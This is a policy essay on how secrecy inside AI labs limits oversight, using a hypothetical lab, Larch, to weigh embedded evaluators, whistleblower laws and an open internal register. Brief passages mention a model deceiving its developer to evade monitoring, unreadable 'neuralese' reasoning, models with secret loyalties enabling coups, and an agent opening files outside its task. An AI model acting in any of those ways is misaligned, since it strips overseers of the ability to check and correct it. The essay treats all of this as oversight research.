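Apollo can suggest staff to add to OpenAI's approved list, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish what any of them say.

Suppose Apollo worked at Larch under the same terms, and an engineer told it that staff were using the untested checkpoint 74. If Apollo could find checkpoint 74 in the deployment records, it could publish the fact as its own finding. If those records were outside its agreed access, it would have to ask Larch to confirm the engineer's account. If Larch refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said. Asking could also expose the engineer, because Larch's managers would know that one of a few people had mentioned checkpoint 74.

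The restriction is tightest for facts that exist only in people's memories. Suppose a manager at Larch told an evaluator, in person, to skip the pathogen tests. Apollo could notice the missing results but would probably find no record of the instruction. The evaluator's testimony would then be the only evidence that someone had skipped the tests deliberately, and Apollo couldn't publish it without Larch's agreement.

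### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she added. OpenAI's staff do much of their work on Slack, so assessors without it miss most of the informal discussion in which an employee might mention a delay or a worrying result.

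Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He had recently lost his job there, so he isn't neutral, but Transluce agrees with him about the access, writing that its own "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors. He also pointed out that the company had linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

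OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. If OpenAI considers the current agreements a first step towards what Altman promised, it could set a date for the rest.

### What evaluators add to staff testimony

Embedded evaluators can combine facts from several teams. METR compared Anthropic's benchmark scores with its computing power, staffing and employees' estimates. An engineer on one team would normally know only part of this. At Larch, an evaluator with the access METR has at Anthropic could look up which checkpoint the testers had examined and which one the staff were using.

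Outside evaluators can also publish their criticisms. Under an agreement with Anthropic, METR published its criticism that the company's risk report understated the pace of its research. An employee who said the same thing publicly would probably break a confidentiality rule and lose her job. METR's researchers are also likely to be better than a typical employee at recognising a flawed test, because they assess models at several companies.

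Narrow scopes can remove much of the first advantage by dividing assessors much as compartments divide staff. Suppose Larch lets one organisation examine its tests and another examine its internal deployment. The first reports that checkpoint 61 passed, and the second reports that checkpoint 74 has behaved well so far. Both are accurate, but unless the two organisations compare checkpoint numbers, neither will notice that Larch deployed an untested model.

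### Six people and a lot of records

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, replied that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks have teams of examiners and decades of experience with them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

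Anthropic's figures suggest he has a point. One of its automated systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week. If each of METR's six staff read 40 a day and did nothing else, they would read 1,200 a week, or a little over 1%. They can also take random samples or search with AI. A random sample works well for finding a problem that occurs in one transcript in 50, but it could easily miss a decision that someone recorded only in the minutes of one meeting.

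The six evaluators also work for one organisation, under one agreement, and publish joint reports, so they aren't independent witnesses. Pressure that silenced one would probably silence the others.

That pressure comes mainly from the labs' power to refuse access. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their assessors, and an organisation that embarrasses one of them may worry about not being invited back. METR acknowledged a milder version of this problem in its report on the four labs. The recent agreements reduce the pressure by letting assessors disclose refusals and dispute redactions, but only a legal requirement for audits could oblige a lab to sign another agreement.

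### METR's own compartments

METR also compartmentalizes, so only some of its staff see a given lab's secrets. In February 2026, it described six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Under these rules, only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's answers, and METR makes a separate private copy of its code for each evaluation. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. The rules help persuade companies to share their secrets with METR.

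Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which studied Anthropic's acceleration, but she had no part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explained that she hadn't seen the unredacted report, so she had much the same evidence as the public. She concluded from the redacted version that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which roughly means that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

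METR's policy also bars staff from using non-public information to comment on labs. If a researcher noticed a breach unrelated to her assignment, she couldn't simply mention it to a journalist or to a colleague on another project. She would have to raise it within METR, and its leaders would have to work out whether their agreement with the lab allowed them to publish it.

The unreleased models in the Anthropic study had codenames as well. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, using names Anthropic had supplied, and said it understood that the company used different ones internally. An Anthropic engineer who reads about Model 3 may therefore not recognise it as a model she worked on. She could try to identify it from its training dates, since its training run ended in August or September. But if METR had described a test of Model 3 that never took place, she might not notice the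 error, even if she knew that no such test had been run on the model she worked on.

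## What do AI laws ask of employees who hold part of the picture?

AI laws mostly protect employees who have good grounds to think something is wrong, and someone with a partial view may not have them. In California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, an employee's protection can also depend on her job. New York, Illinois and the European Union have broader rules, but no whistleblower law helps an employee who doesn't realise that what she knows matters. Mandatory reports and audits can bring facts together even if no one suspects a problem.

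### Who counts in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. If Larch breaks a promise in its framework, it violates state law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

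SB 53 gives its widest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from the theft of model weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

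A covered employee can report a violation of the act. She can also report a danger that breaks no law if she has reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

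A covered employee can take her report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her managers or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who aren't covered, but only when they report violations of law.

Nobody yet knows how many people the definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading could include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. Courts may have to choose between the two. Contractors get no protection under either reading, although labs often hire them to test models.

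Lawmakers narrowed the group of people the bill protects in early September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed it. Early drafts had also covered contractors, board members and company officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies, and that he took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. The act covers foreseeable risks and violations that have hurt nobody, so the article's claim that employees have no protection before harm occurs is too strong.

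### The engineer with the missing fact

Suppose Larch commits in its framework only to testing models "as appropriate" before internal deployment. The evaluators, who are covered employees, know that checkpoint 61 passed its tests. An engineer on the product team has installed checkpoint 74 for all staff. She sees in the evaluation report that the tests were run on checkpoint 61, and worries that her colleagues are using a dangerous model that nobody has tested. Her job is to maintain internal software, so she probably isn't a covered employee.

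If the engineer writes to the attorney general, California law protects her only if she has reasonable cause to think Larch broke the law. Larch's framework is so vague that she may not have reasonable cause. The law would protect an evaluator who reported the same danger, but he doesn't know that staff are using checkpoint 74. The engineer could tell him and let him make the report. But Larch's compartment rules may forbid her from telling him, and the law might not protect her if Larch punished her for it.

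If the framework instead commits Larch to testing the exact version its staff use, the two numbers give the engineer good reason to think Larch has violated SB 53, and she has protection whatever her job is. A precise commitment therefore protects many more employees than a vague one.

Unfortunately, it also gives Larch more ways to violate the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that protecting reports of danger only when a company had broken its own policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 doesn't limit protection that way, but it gives a lab's lawyers a similar reason to prefer wording like "as appropriate".

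### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update whoever files a report each month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report are not sent that report or the response to it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks other employees can most likely also use the channel to report a violation of law.

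A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that what she knows points to a catastrophic danger or a violation. An honest suspicion is enough, which suits someone with a partial view. But protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which depends on what a sensible person would conclude from the same facts. If she reports an honest hunch and Larch works out who she is, SB 53 may not protect her. Larch can identify her more easily when few people can see the records she mentions.

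The channel could also help someone recognise a breach that no single employee had seen, if an evaluator, a training engineer and a product engineer each sent in one fact. But in the accidental version of the checkpoint story, all three think Larch has kept its promise, so none of them has a reason to write.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, her employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Because the employer holds the records, this burden would matter a great deal in disputes like those at OpenAI. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

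### New York, Illinois, Brussels and Washington

Several other laws would treat Larch's engineer better than California's does, at least on paper.

| Law | Status | Who has protection | What they must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | In force | Covered employees | With reasonable cause, that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act |
| California: general law | In force | All employees | With reasonable cause, that someone has violated a law |
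| New York: general law | In force; the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Employees and contractors | Reasonably, that there is a violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| Illinois: general law | In force; annual audits under SB 315 from 2028 | All employees | In good faith, that there is a violation or a substantial and specific danger |
| EU: Whistleblowing Directive | Adopted in 2019; extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who meet the company through their work | With reasonable grounds, that the information is true |
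| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Reasonably, that there is a violation or an unaddressed danger |

New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to manage and report their risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's text as substantially identical to SB 53's. The main difference is who can report safely, because New York relies on its existing whistleblower law. That law has no 50-casualty threshold, and a serious danger to one person can be enough to protect an employee who reports it.

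Illinois has the lowest bar for what an employee must believe. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the state's general law protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. Larch's engineer could meet that test with only two checkpoint numbers, if they made her sincerely worried about such a danger. But she would have to work in Illinois to be protected, and most people who build the leading models work in California.

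The EU directive is the only one of these laws that explicitly protects reports of "reasonable suspicions", and it also covers potential violations and attempts to hide them. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting problems under the AI Act, according to Transformer. The directive covers violations of EU law, so it wouldn't protect an employee who reports that a lab broke a voluntary promise that goes beyond the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the tool but couldn't count on European law to protect her job.

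The federal bill would apply nationwide and would cover contractors, as well as dangers that don't involve breaking a law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with some bipartisan support. According to Transformer in December 2025, new federal protection was unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

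### Trade secrets in a report

A useful report about Juniper may have to include a trade secret, such as the training stage that made checkpoint 74 more capable. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The law applies in every state, and a suspicion is enough. The immunity doesn't cover giving the secret to a journalist.

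But the immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no legal violation. A covered employee in California could report such a danger, keep her job and still be sued for revealing the secret. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but a court would have to agree. Whistleblowers in New York and Illinois face the same risk, and the federal bill would probably not remove it.

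The EU directive makes it lawful to disclose a trade secret in a report that meets the directive's conditions. The authority that receives the report may use the secret only as far as it needs to follow up.

California also limits what happens to a secret after officials receive it. Covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The attorney general may pass them to other agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. Bullock and Arnold recommended a secure government office for these reports, partly because labs have less reason to oppose whistleblower laws if they trust officials to keep secrets.

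### What the state learns about internal use

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new model when they make it available to outsiders. If only Larch's own staff use Juniper, the public gets no such report. Instead, Larch must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for these summaries, where members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The office must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

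Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the public-records law, so California has in effect created its own compartment. The summaries go to one office, and covered employees' reports usually go to another, the attorney general's. An official could read that Juniper passed its tests and never see a letter about checkpoint 74, unless the attorney general forwarded it.

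Larch's engineer probably can't read the summary either. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and it protects employees who report such statements, but that doesn't help an employee correct a statement she hasn't seen.

The act gives labs one reason to tell staff more. An employee who reasonably believes that her company failed to report a critical safety incident on time can report that failure. The Institute for Law & AI expects this to encourage companies to tell staff when a report has been filed, so that employees don't go to the attorney general unnecessarily.

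### Which facts only regulators would get

SB 53 specifies little about what a summary must contain, and two papers from 2026 propose what to include. In one, Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer argue that its riskiest internal model is safe enough to use, given what the model or a malicious employee could do, would want to do and would have the chance to do. If a change seriously undermined that argument, the developer would have 14 days to send a full update. Otherwise it would report every three months.

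Under this plan, Larch would have to send a new report if the extra training made checkpoint 74 riskier than the model covered in its last report. It would also have to explain why it left out any important evidence, because a regulator can't otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Larch would therefore have to explain a missing pathogen test, and whoever wrote the explanation would have to find out why nobody ran the test.

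Delaney and colleagues would put facts about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. These include how the lab vets staff, how it monitors their use of models, who qualifies for access, and roughly how many people have each level of access. A malicious insider could use these details as a guide. But the numbers at each level would also help outsiders estimate how many employees could witness a breach. A rough total would be much less useful to a thief than the rules for getting access.

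Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would have labs publish more in summary form. They list questions for labs to answer about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, including roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. Labs would give regulators or trusted outside assessors the sensitive details, such as exactly which employees have access, how the safeguards work and where in training the lab uses its models. Labs would also keep figures on computing power private where publishing them might push rivals to go faster.

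One of the four facts they consider most important is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. This figure would be valuable at a lab where agents do much of the work. If it fell from 90% to 20%, readers would know that a much smaller share of changes had a potential witness, and rivals would learn nothing about the changes themselves.

### Why audits matter more in a closed lab

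Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify a report without access to the models and systems it describes, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That record deters a lab from misleading only if someone is likely to discover the false statement. It also doesn't help with honest mistakes. Larch's manager could mistakenly write that Juniper had passed, and SB 53 doesn't penalise a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

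Better legal protection does little in a tightly compartmentalized lab. Even with witnesses six times as likely to speak up, the earlier model gave only a 3% chance that anyone would report a three-fact breach. Suppose instead that an auditor picks ten of Larch's 40 internal deployments at random each year and compares the tested checkpoint with the one in use. As long as he can open the records, he has a 25% chance of examining Juniper each year, however few employees can see both checkpoint numbers.

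SB 53 doesn't require such audits because lawmakers removed third-party auditing from the bill before it passed. A framework only has to describe how the company uses outside assessors. OpenAI and Anthropic bring in evaluators under voluntary agreements. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would be most useful if auditors could choose which records to open. If Larch chose the records, it could show the auditors the genuine report on checkpoint 61.

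## How should a lab trade secrecy against internal visibility?

Measures that protect weights generally hide less from staff than measures that protect methods. The table compares eight common measures. Nobody has measured their effect on visibility, so the last column is a judgement.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | What most staff stop seeing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying weights | Weights | Almost nothing. They can still question the model and read its test results. |
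| Two-person approval | Weights | Almost nothing. A second person now knows about each access. |
| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use | Weights | Little, if they can still tell which version is running. |
| Isolated networks | Weights and methods | Little if only the weights are inside, but a lot if logs and test results are too. |
| Closed code repositories | Methods | Changes to training code and test scripts outside their own project. |
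| Secret project names | Methods and plans | Which documents concern the same model, or that the model exists. |
| Restricted evaluation results | Methods and dangerous details | Whether the lab ran its tests, and what it found. |
| Personnel vetting | Everything | Nothing directly, but intrusive vetting may deter dissenters. |

### Measures that hide little

In 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include two-person approval for access to weights, limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and a rule that only approved programs can run. None of these stops an employee from reading a test report. Anthropic expected its first version to have flaws, but fixing them wouldn't require hiding more information from staff.

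Hardware encryption is similar. SecurityWeek describes a system that keeps data encrypted in storage and in transit, and decrypts it only inside a heavily protected enclave. Larch's staff could question Juniper as usual. Some such hardware can also produce a signed record of what it is running, which would help staff check whether they are using the model the evaluators tested.

How much an isolated network limits what staff can see depends on what the lab puts on it. City AM reported that OpenAI used isolated, offline environments to develop sensitive projects such as o1. If Larch keeps only Juniper's weights and training code on such a network, staff lose little of what they need to check Larch's promises. If it also moves the test results there, they lose most of it.

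### What protecting methods requires

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's security levels from model weights to algorithmic secrets, and calls compartmentalization the central principle for protecting them. At level 2, teams share sensitive research informally with whoever needs it. At level 3, each compartment gets a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Level 4 adds separate encryption keys, and level 5 bars staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time.

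In one example, a researcher named Dr. Chen chooses training data and wants to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into Slack. At level 3, someone on the recipe team writes her a summary that omits the techniques, and the system logs the transfer. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, so her request goes through administrators who can't read technical material.

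The summary is a sensible way to answer a research question, but it works less well for checking whether a team kept a promise, because that team writes the answer. If Dr. Chen wanted to know whether the other team had tested its latest model, at level 3 she could at least find the person who had written "yes" and ask what they meant.

Some of RAND's measures would help a witness. Level 2 includes whistleblower protection. Level 4 includes records that nobody can overwrite, and compulsory holidays, during which a replacement might notice something the usual person had hidden. Other level 4 measures would hurt a witness, such as marking each copy of a document to trace a leak to one reader and planting false information to catch leakers. An employee who found alarming evidence would have to wonder whether it was bait. The level 5 rule against working in several compartments would also exclude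 compliance officers who can see into all of them, unless the lab made an exception.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and list only one of them as having expertise in AI safety. They studied theft and leaks, and take no position on which methods a lab should keep secret. The harms they discuss are mostly to productivity, collaboration and culture. A lab that adopts their levels therefore has to work out for itself how much they would weaken oversight.

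### The case for tighter secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He argued that American labs were failing to protect the discoveries that would lead to human-level AI, and that China could keep up by stealing them. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, warned in its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project* that American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage.

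According to RAND's figures, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could match a model's performance with an eighth of the computing power. It could also reuse the methods for its next model, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model. It would still need chips, data and skilled engineers.

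Stolen weights become dangerous sooner because a thief can run the model immediately and train away its safeguards. If Juniper could help someone build a biological weapon, the theft would make that help available to people Larch had never agreed to serve.

These are good reasons to protect weights and methods, but much weaker ones to hide whether Larch tested checkpoint 74.

Secrecy about methods may also protect a lab's lead for less time in future. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, said in a talk released in November 2026 that confidentiality would become a less effective defence, according to ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*. The article adds that AI systems may let a rival rediscover a technique without stealing it. If so, a lab would give up internal visibility for a shorter lead, although a few months' lead can still matter a great deal when models improve quickly.

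### Secrecy and power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation from soldiers and officials that past coups needed. They were especially worried about a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems, and about models with secret loyalties, which are trained to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone's. Compartments make both easier to hide. An engineer who can read all the training data might notice examples that teach the model to favour the chief executive. If only six people can read the data, the chief executive has to persuade or deceive only those six.

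Stix and colleagues also warned that a company using powerful AI internally could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. They suggested that before a company starts using an advanced model, it share a description of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards with cleared staff and government agencies. This would let more people see the information while still restricting access to it.

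Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, expects that by default only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams will know about the first AI that matches the best human experts. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. That delay matters more if the company is using the model to build its successor.

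His group went much further in July 2026. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends publishing nearly all AI research, including code and experiments, as part of a US-China agreement. Weights and some data would stay secret. The plan gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share that would leak |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% |
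| Keep research inside a secure site, but publish edited reports and let researchers come and go | 47% |
| Keep researchers on the site and let almost no information out | 14% |

The AI Futures Project says it isn't expert in security, so the differences between its figures are more useful than the exact numbers. It thinks people would carry many of the secrets out in their heads, which is why filtering the reports makes a difference of only 20 percentage points. Confining the lab's researchers would make a far larger difference, but no company could do that to its staff.

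The plan is poor advice for a lab acting alone. It would discourage companies from racing because a new method would give none of them a lasting advantage, but that works only if they all publish. If Larch published and its rivals didn't, it would lose its lead to them. Another drawback, acknowledged in the plan, is that companies that couldn't hide their results might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. A milder version of this could happen inside Larch, where a manager might cancel a test because 2,000 colleagues would see the model fail.

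### Cotra's argument for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, made a narrower argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026). She says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

She gives three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which they now mostly learn about from published papers and reports. Scientists who don't stand to profit from faster AI could take part in setting standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, since they can't tell from a verdict alone whether the investigation was tough or friendly. She offers as an example METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which explained METR's methods but left out the prompts and code.

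The strongest reply starts from her first benefit. A competitor can copy a safety practice only if it learns the details, but those details may also explain how to build a more capable model. Once published, they are available to even the least careful company and can't be withdrawn. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic made a similar argument when he defended the redactions in METR's study of the company. Safety information and trade secrets do overlap. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging risk (Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*).

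Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some intellectual property, so the reply is mainly an argument about what to redact. It is convincing for a description of a training method, but not for the date of a test, the number of incidents or the version that staff are using. It also isn't a reason to keep employees from seeing facts that the company won't publish.

### The architecture problem

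The hardest decision is how widely to share a model's architecture, or basic design, within the lab. Architecture is valuable, and a person can leak it from memory. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party. But architecture also affects whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, which is a reason to let more employees see it.

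An ordinary language model passes numbers through a fixed series of layers and then writes a piece of text, which it reads before producing the next. To reason at length, it has to write much of its reasoning down. A different design could pass its internal numbers back through the layers many times before writing anything. Researchers call this reasoning "neuralese", and they can't read it directly.

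For its report on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, METR asked each company about such designs, and all four said they didn't use them. Cotra writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that each question needed an obvious link to the risk METR was studying, so METR couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owner whether he knew of any unlocked doors.

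According to the AI 2040 plan, each company wants to explore neuralese in case a rival does. Once a company has invested in neuralese, it also has an incentive to persuade government auditors that the idea is safer than it sounds.

Larch could tell all staff what the architecture does while keeping secret how it works. Suppose Juniper has 100 layers, so it can take up to 100 sequential steps between one piece of text and the next. The training team then lets it go through the layers 20 times before writing, which raises the maximum to 2,000 steps. Larch could disclose that the maximum amount of unwritten reasoning had risen 20-fold without explaining how the team trained a model to use it.

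A rival who heard about that disclosure would learn that the idea works, which might save them months of failed experiments. Larch could give away less by saying only "more than tenfold". Outsiders may also work some of it out themselves, because a model's speed and answers can reveal part of its architecture.

Staff could partly check the claim by giving Juniper hard problems and forbidding it to write out its working. If it suddenly solved much harder problems than before, it might be doing more of its reasoning without writing it out. But it might also have become better at short calculations, and only someone who could see the architecture could tell which. A compliance officer and an embedded evaluator should therefore be able to read the full design, even if neither may describe it to anyone else.

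If Larch has promised to keep Juniper's reasoning readable, it should tell staff the rough figure, even though that means giving up some secrecy. If it won't, it shouldn't make the promise, because almost nobody could tell whether it had kept it.

### An access policy for Larch

Larch could keep an open register that all 2,000 employees can read. For each training run, it would list the total computing power used, the tests planned and completed, the versions in use and any incidents. The training data, architecture, training methods and test questions would stay in compartments. So would detailed answers about pathogens or cyberattacks, which could be dangerous in themselves.

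Because 2,000 people read the register, Larch should assume that a rival will eventually see it. Before adding a type of fact, Larch should ask how much harm would result if a rival saw it. It can publish less than it shows its staff, but it shouldn't rely on 2,000 people to keep a training method secret.

A lab could require both teams to sign a short statement whenever one relies on the other's work. The evaluators would write which checkpoint they had tested, when, and what they had left out. The product team would write which checkpoint it was installing and which evaluation it was relying on. The training team would state whether it expected any training between those two checkpoints to change the model substantially. A research director who wanted to deploy an untested model would then have to get someone to sign a false statement or leave a visible gap in the record.

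Each statement would include a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its weights. Changing the weights changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Staff could therefore tell whether two teams using the name Juniper meant the same model.

**Tamper-evident logs.** Every entry in the register would also contain a fingerprint of the entry before it. If a manager altered an entry from March, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in the next entry. To hide the change, he would have to rewrite every later entry. Larch could prevent that by sending the latest fingerprint each day to an outside law firm, which would learn nothing about Larch's work from it.

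A log like this preserves every entry, true or false, so machines should write as many of them as possible. The software that assigns chips to jobs could record each run's computing power, and the system that installs models could record their fingerprints. Larch could also show how many chips it has and how many the listed runs are using. If it had 60,000 and the listed runs were using only 51,000, staff could ask what the other 9,000 were being used for.

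Some questions will involve compartmentalized work, so Larch would clear a few outsiders, perhaps including an embedded evaluator and a retired judge, whom any employee could approach without permission. An employee could tell them about closed methods that bore on a safety commitment. She might not have to hand over anything, because she could say "compare entries 212 and 219" and the evaluator could open both. Larch then couldn't use its marked copies to identify her.

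Labs have reason to worry that outsiders will leave with their secrets. Reuters reported that measures under discussion include having lab employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and stopping evaluators from working at two labs at once. Larch should choose the second measure, because it makes it harder for secrets to reach a rival and doesn't discourage staff from talking to evaluators. Few employees would report a breach with a colleague from management's side in the room.

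Evaluators may also need to know that the information a model's owner provides is accurate, while the owner wants to keep other information private, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out. The log would let the evaluator confirm that nobody had changed an entry after a complaint. If Larch redacted the resulting report, publicly named independent experts could review it and say whether the redactions removed key evidence, as Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends.

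### One training run

Suppose Larch starts training a new model, Alder. Larch has promised to test the exact version its staff will use, run a pathogen test on every model, and get its directors' approval before using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Date | What all staff can read | What stays in the compartment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Alder's training starts. The evaluators plan 12 tests. | Architecture, training data and methods |
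| 6 October | Evaluators have tested checkpoint 30. It passed 11 tests, and they postponed the pathogen test. Computing used: 83% of the limit. | Test questions, answers and exact scores |
| 20 October | A new training stage starts. The training team expects it to change Alder substantially. | What the stage teaches, and how |
| 3 November | Computing used: 104% of the limit. | How the total divides between stages |
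| 5 November | The staff assistant switches to checkpoint 41. | How Larch makes it run cheaply |
| 9 November | An agent running checkpoint 41 opened files outside its task. | The flaw it exploited, until Larch has fixed it |

A sales manager who has never trained a model could find three problems in this register. Staff are using checkpoint 41, but the evaluators tested only checkpoint 30. Nobody has recorded a pathogen test. Alder has passed the limit, and no entry shows that the directors approved it. There may be innocent explanations, such as an approval that someone forgot to record. Larch should therefore name someone who must answer questions about the register within a week, in a place where everyone can read the replies.

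In the earlier witness model, a three-fact breach had a 0.5% chance of being reported when each employee had a 5% chance of seeing any one fact. If 200 people read Alder's register carefully and each has a 2% chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report rises to 98%. If only 20 people read it, the chance is 33%. Larch could reach more readers by sending every employee a one-page summary each month.

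### What a spy would learn

A spy who copied every entry about Alder would learn roughly when Larch might release it and how much computing power it had needed. A competitor could use this information to time its own release. By comparing dates, it might also guess how much computing power the new training stage took, which would hint at how important the stage was. Larch could make that guess less precise by reporting the computing total once a month, as a rounded percentage.

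Listing the test results and incidents carries more risk. If the register showed that Alder could break into well-defended networks, a foreign state would have more reason to steal its weights. Larch could list the result as "above the company's safety threshold" without describing the attack, and staff would still know that extra safeguards were due. Staff need to know promptly that an incident happened, but the details of a flaw can be withheld until it is fixed.

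The register would not give the spy the weights, architecture, training data or recipe for the new stage. He couldn't build Alder from it, or save much of the development cost. To get those, he would still have to get into a compartment or recruit someone who worked there.

Honest staff would also be unable to learn several things from the register. It can show that the evaluators ran a test, but not whether the test was good. It wouldn't record a manager telling an evaluator in person to test the model leniently. It also couldn't show that Larch had kept its promise to exclude certain pathogen data, because access to the list of training data is restricted. The data team could sign a statement that it had removed the material, but someone from outside the team would still need to be given access and check a sample.
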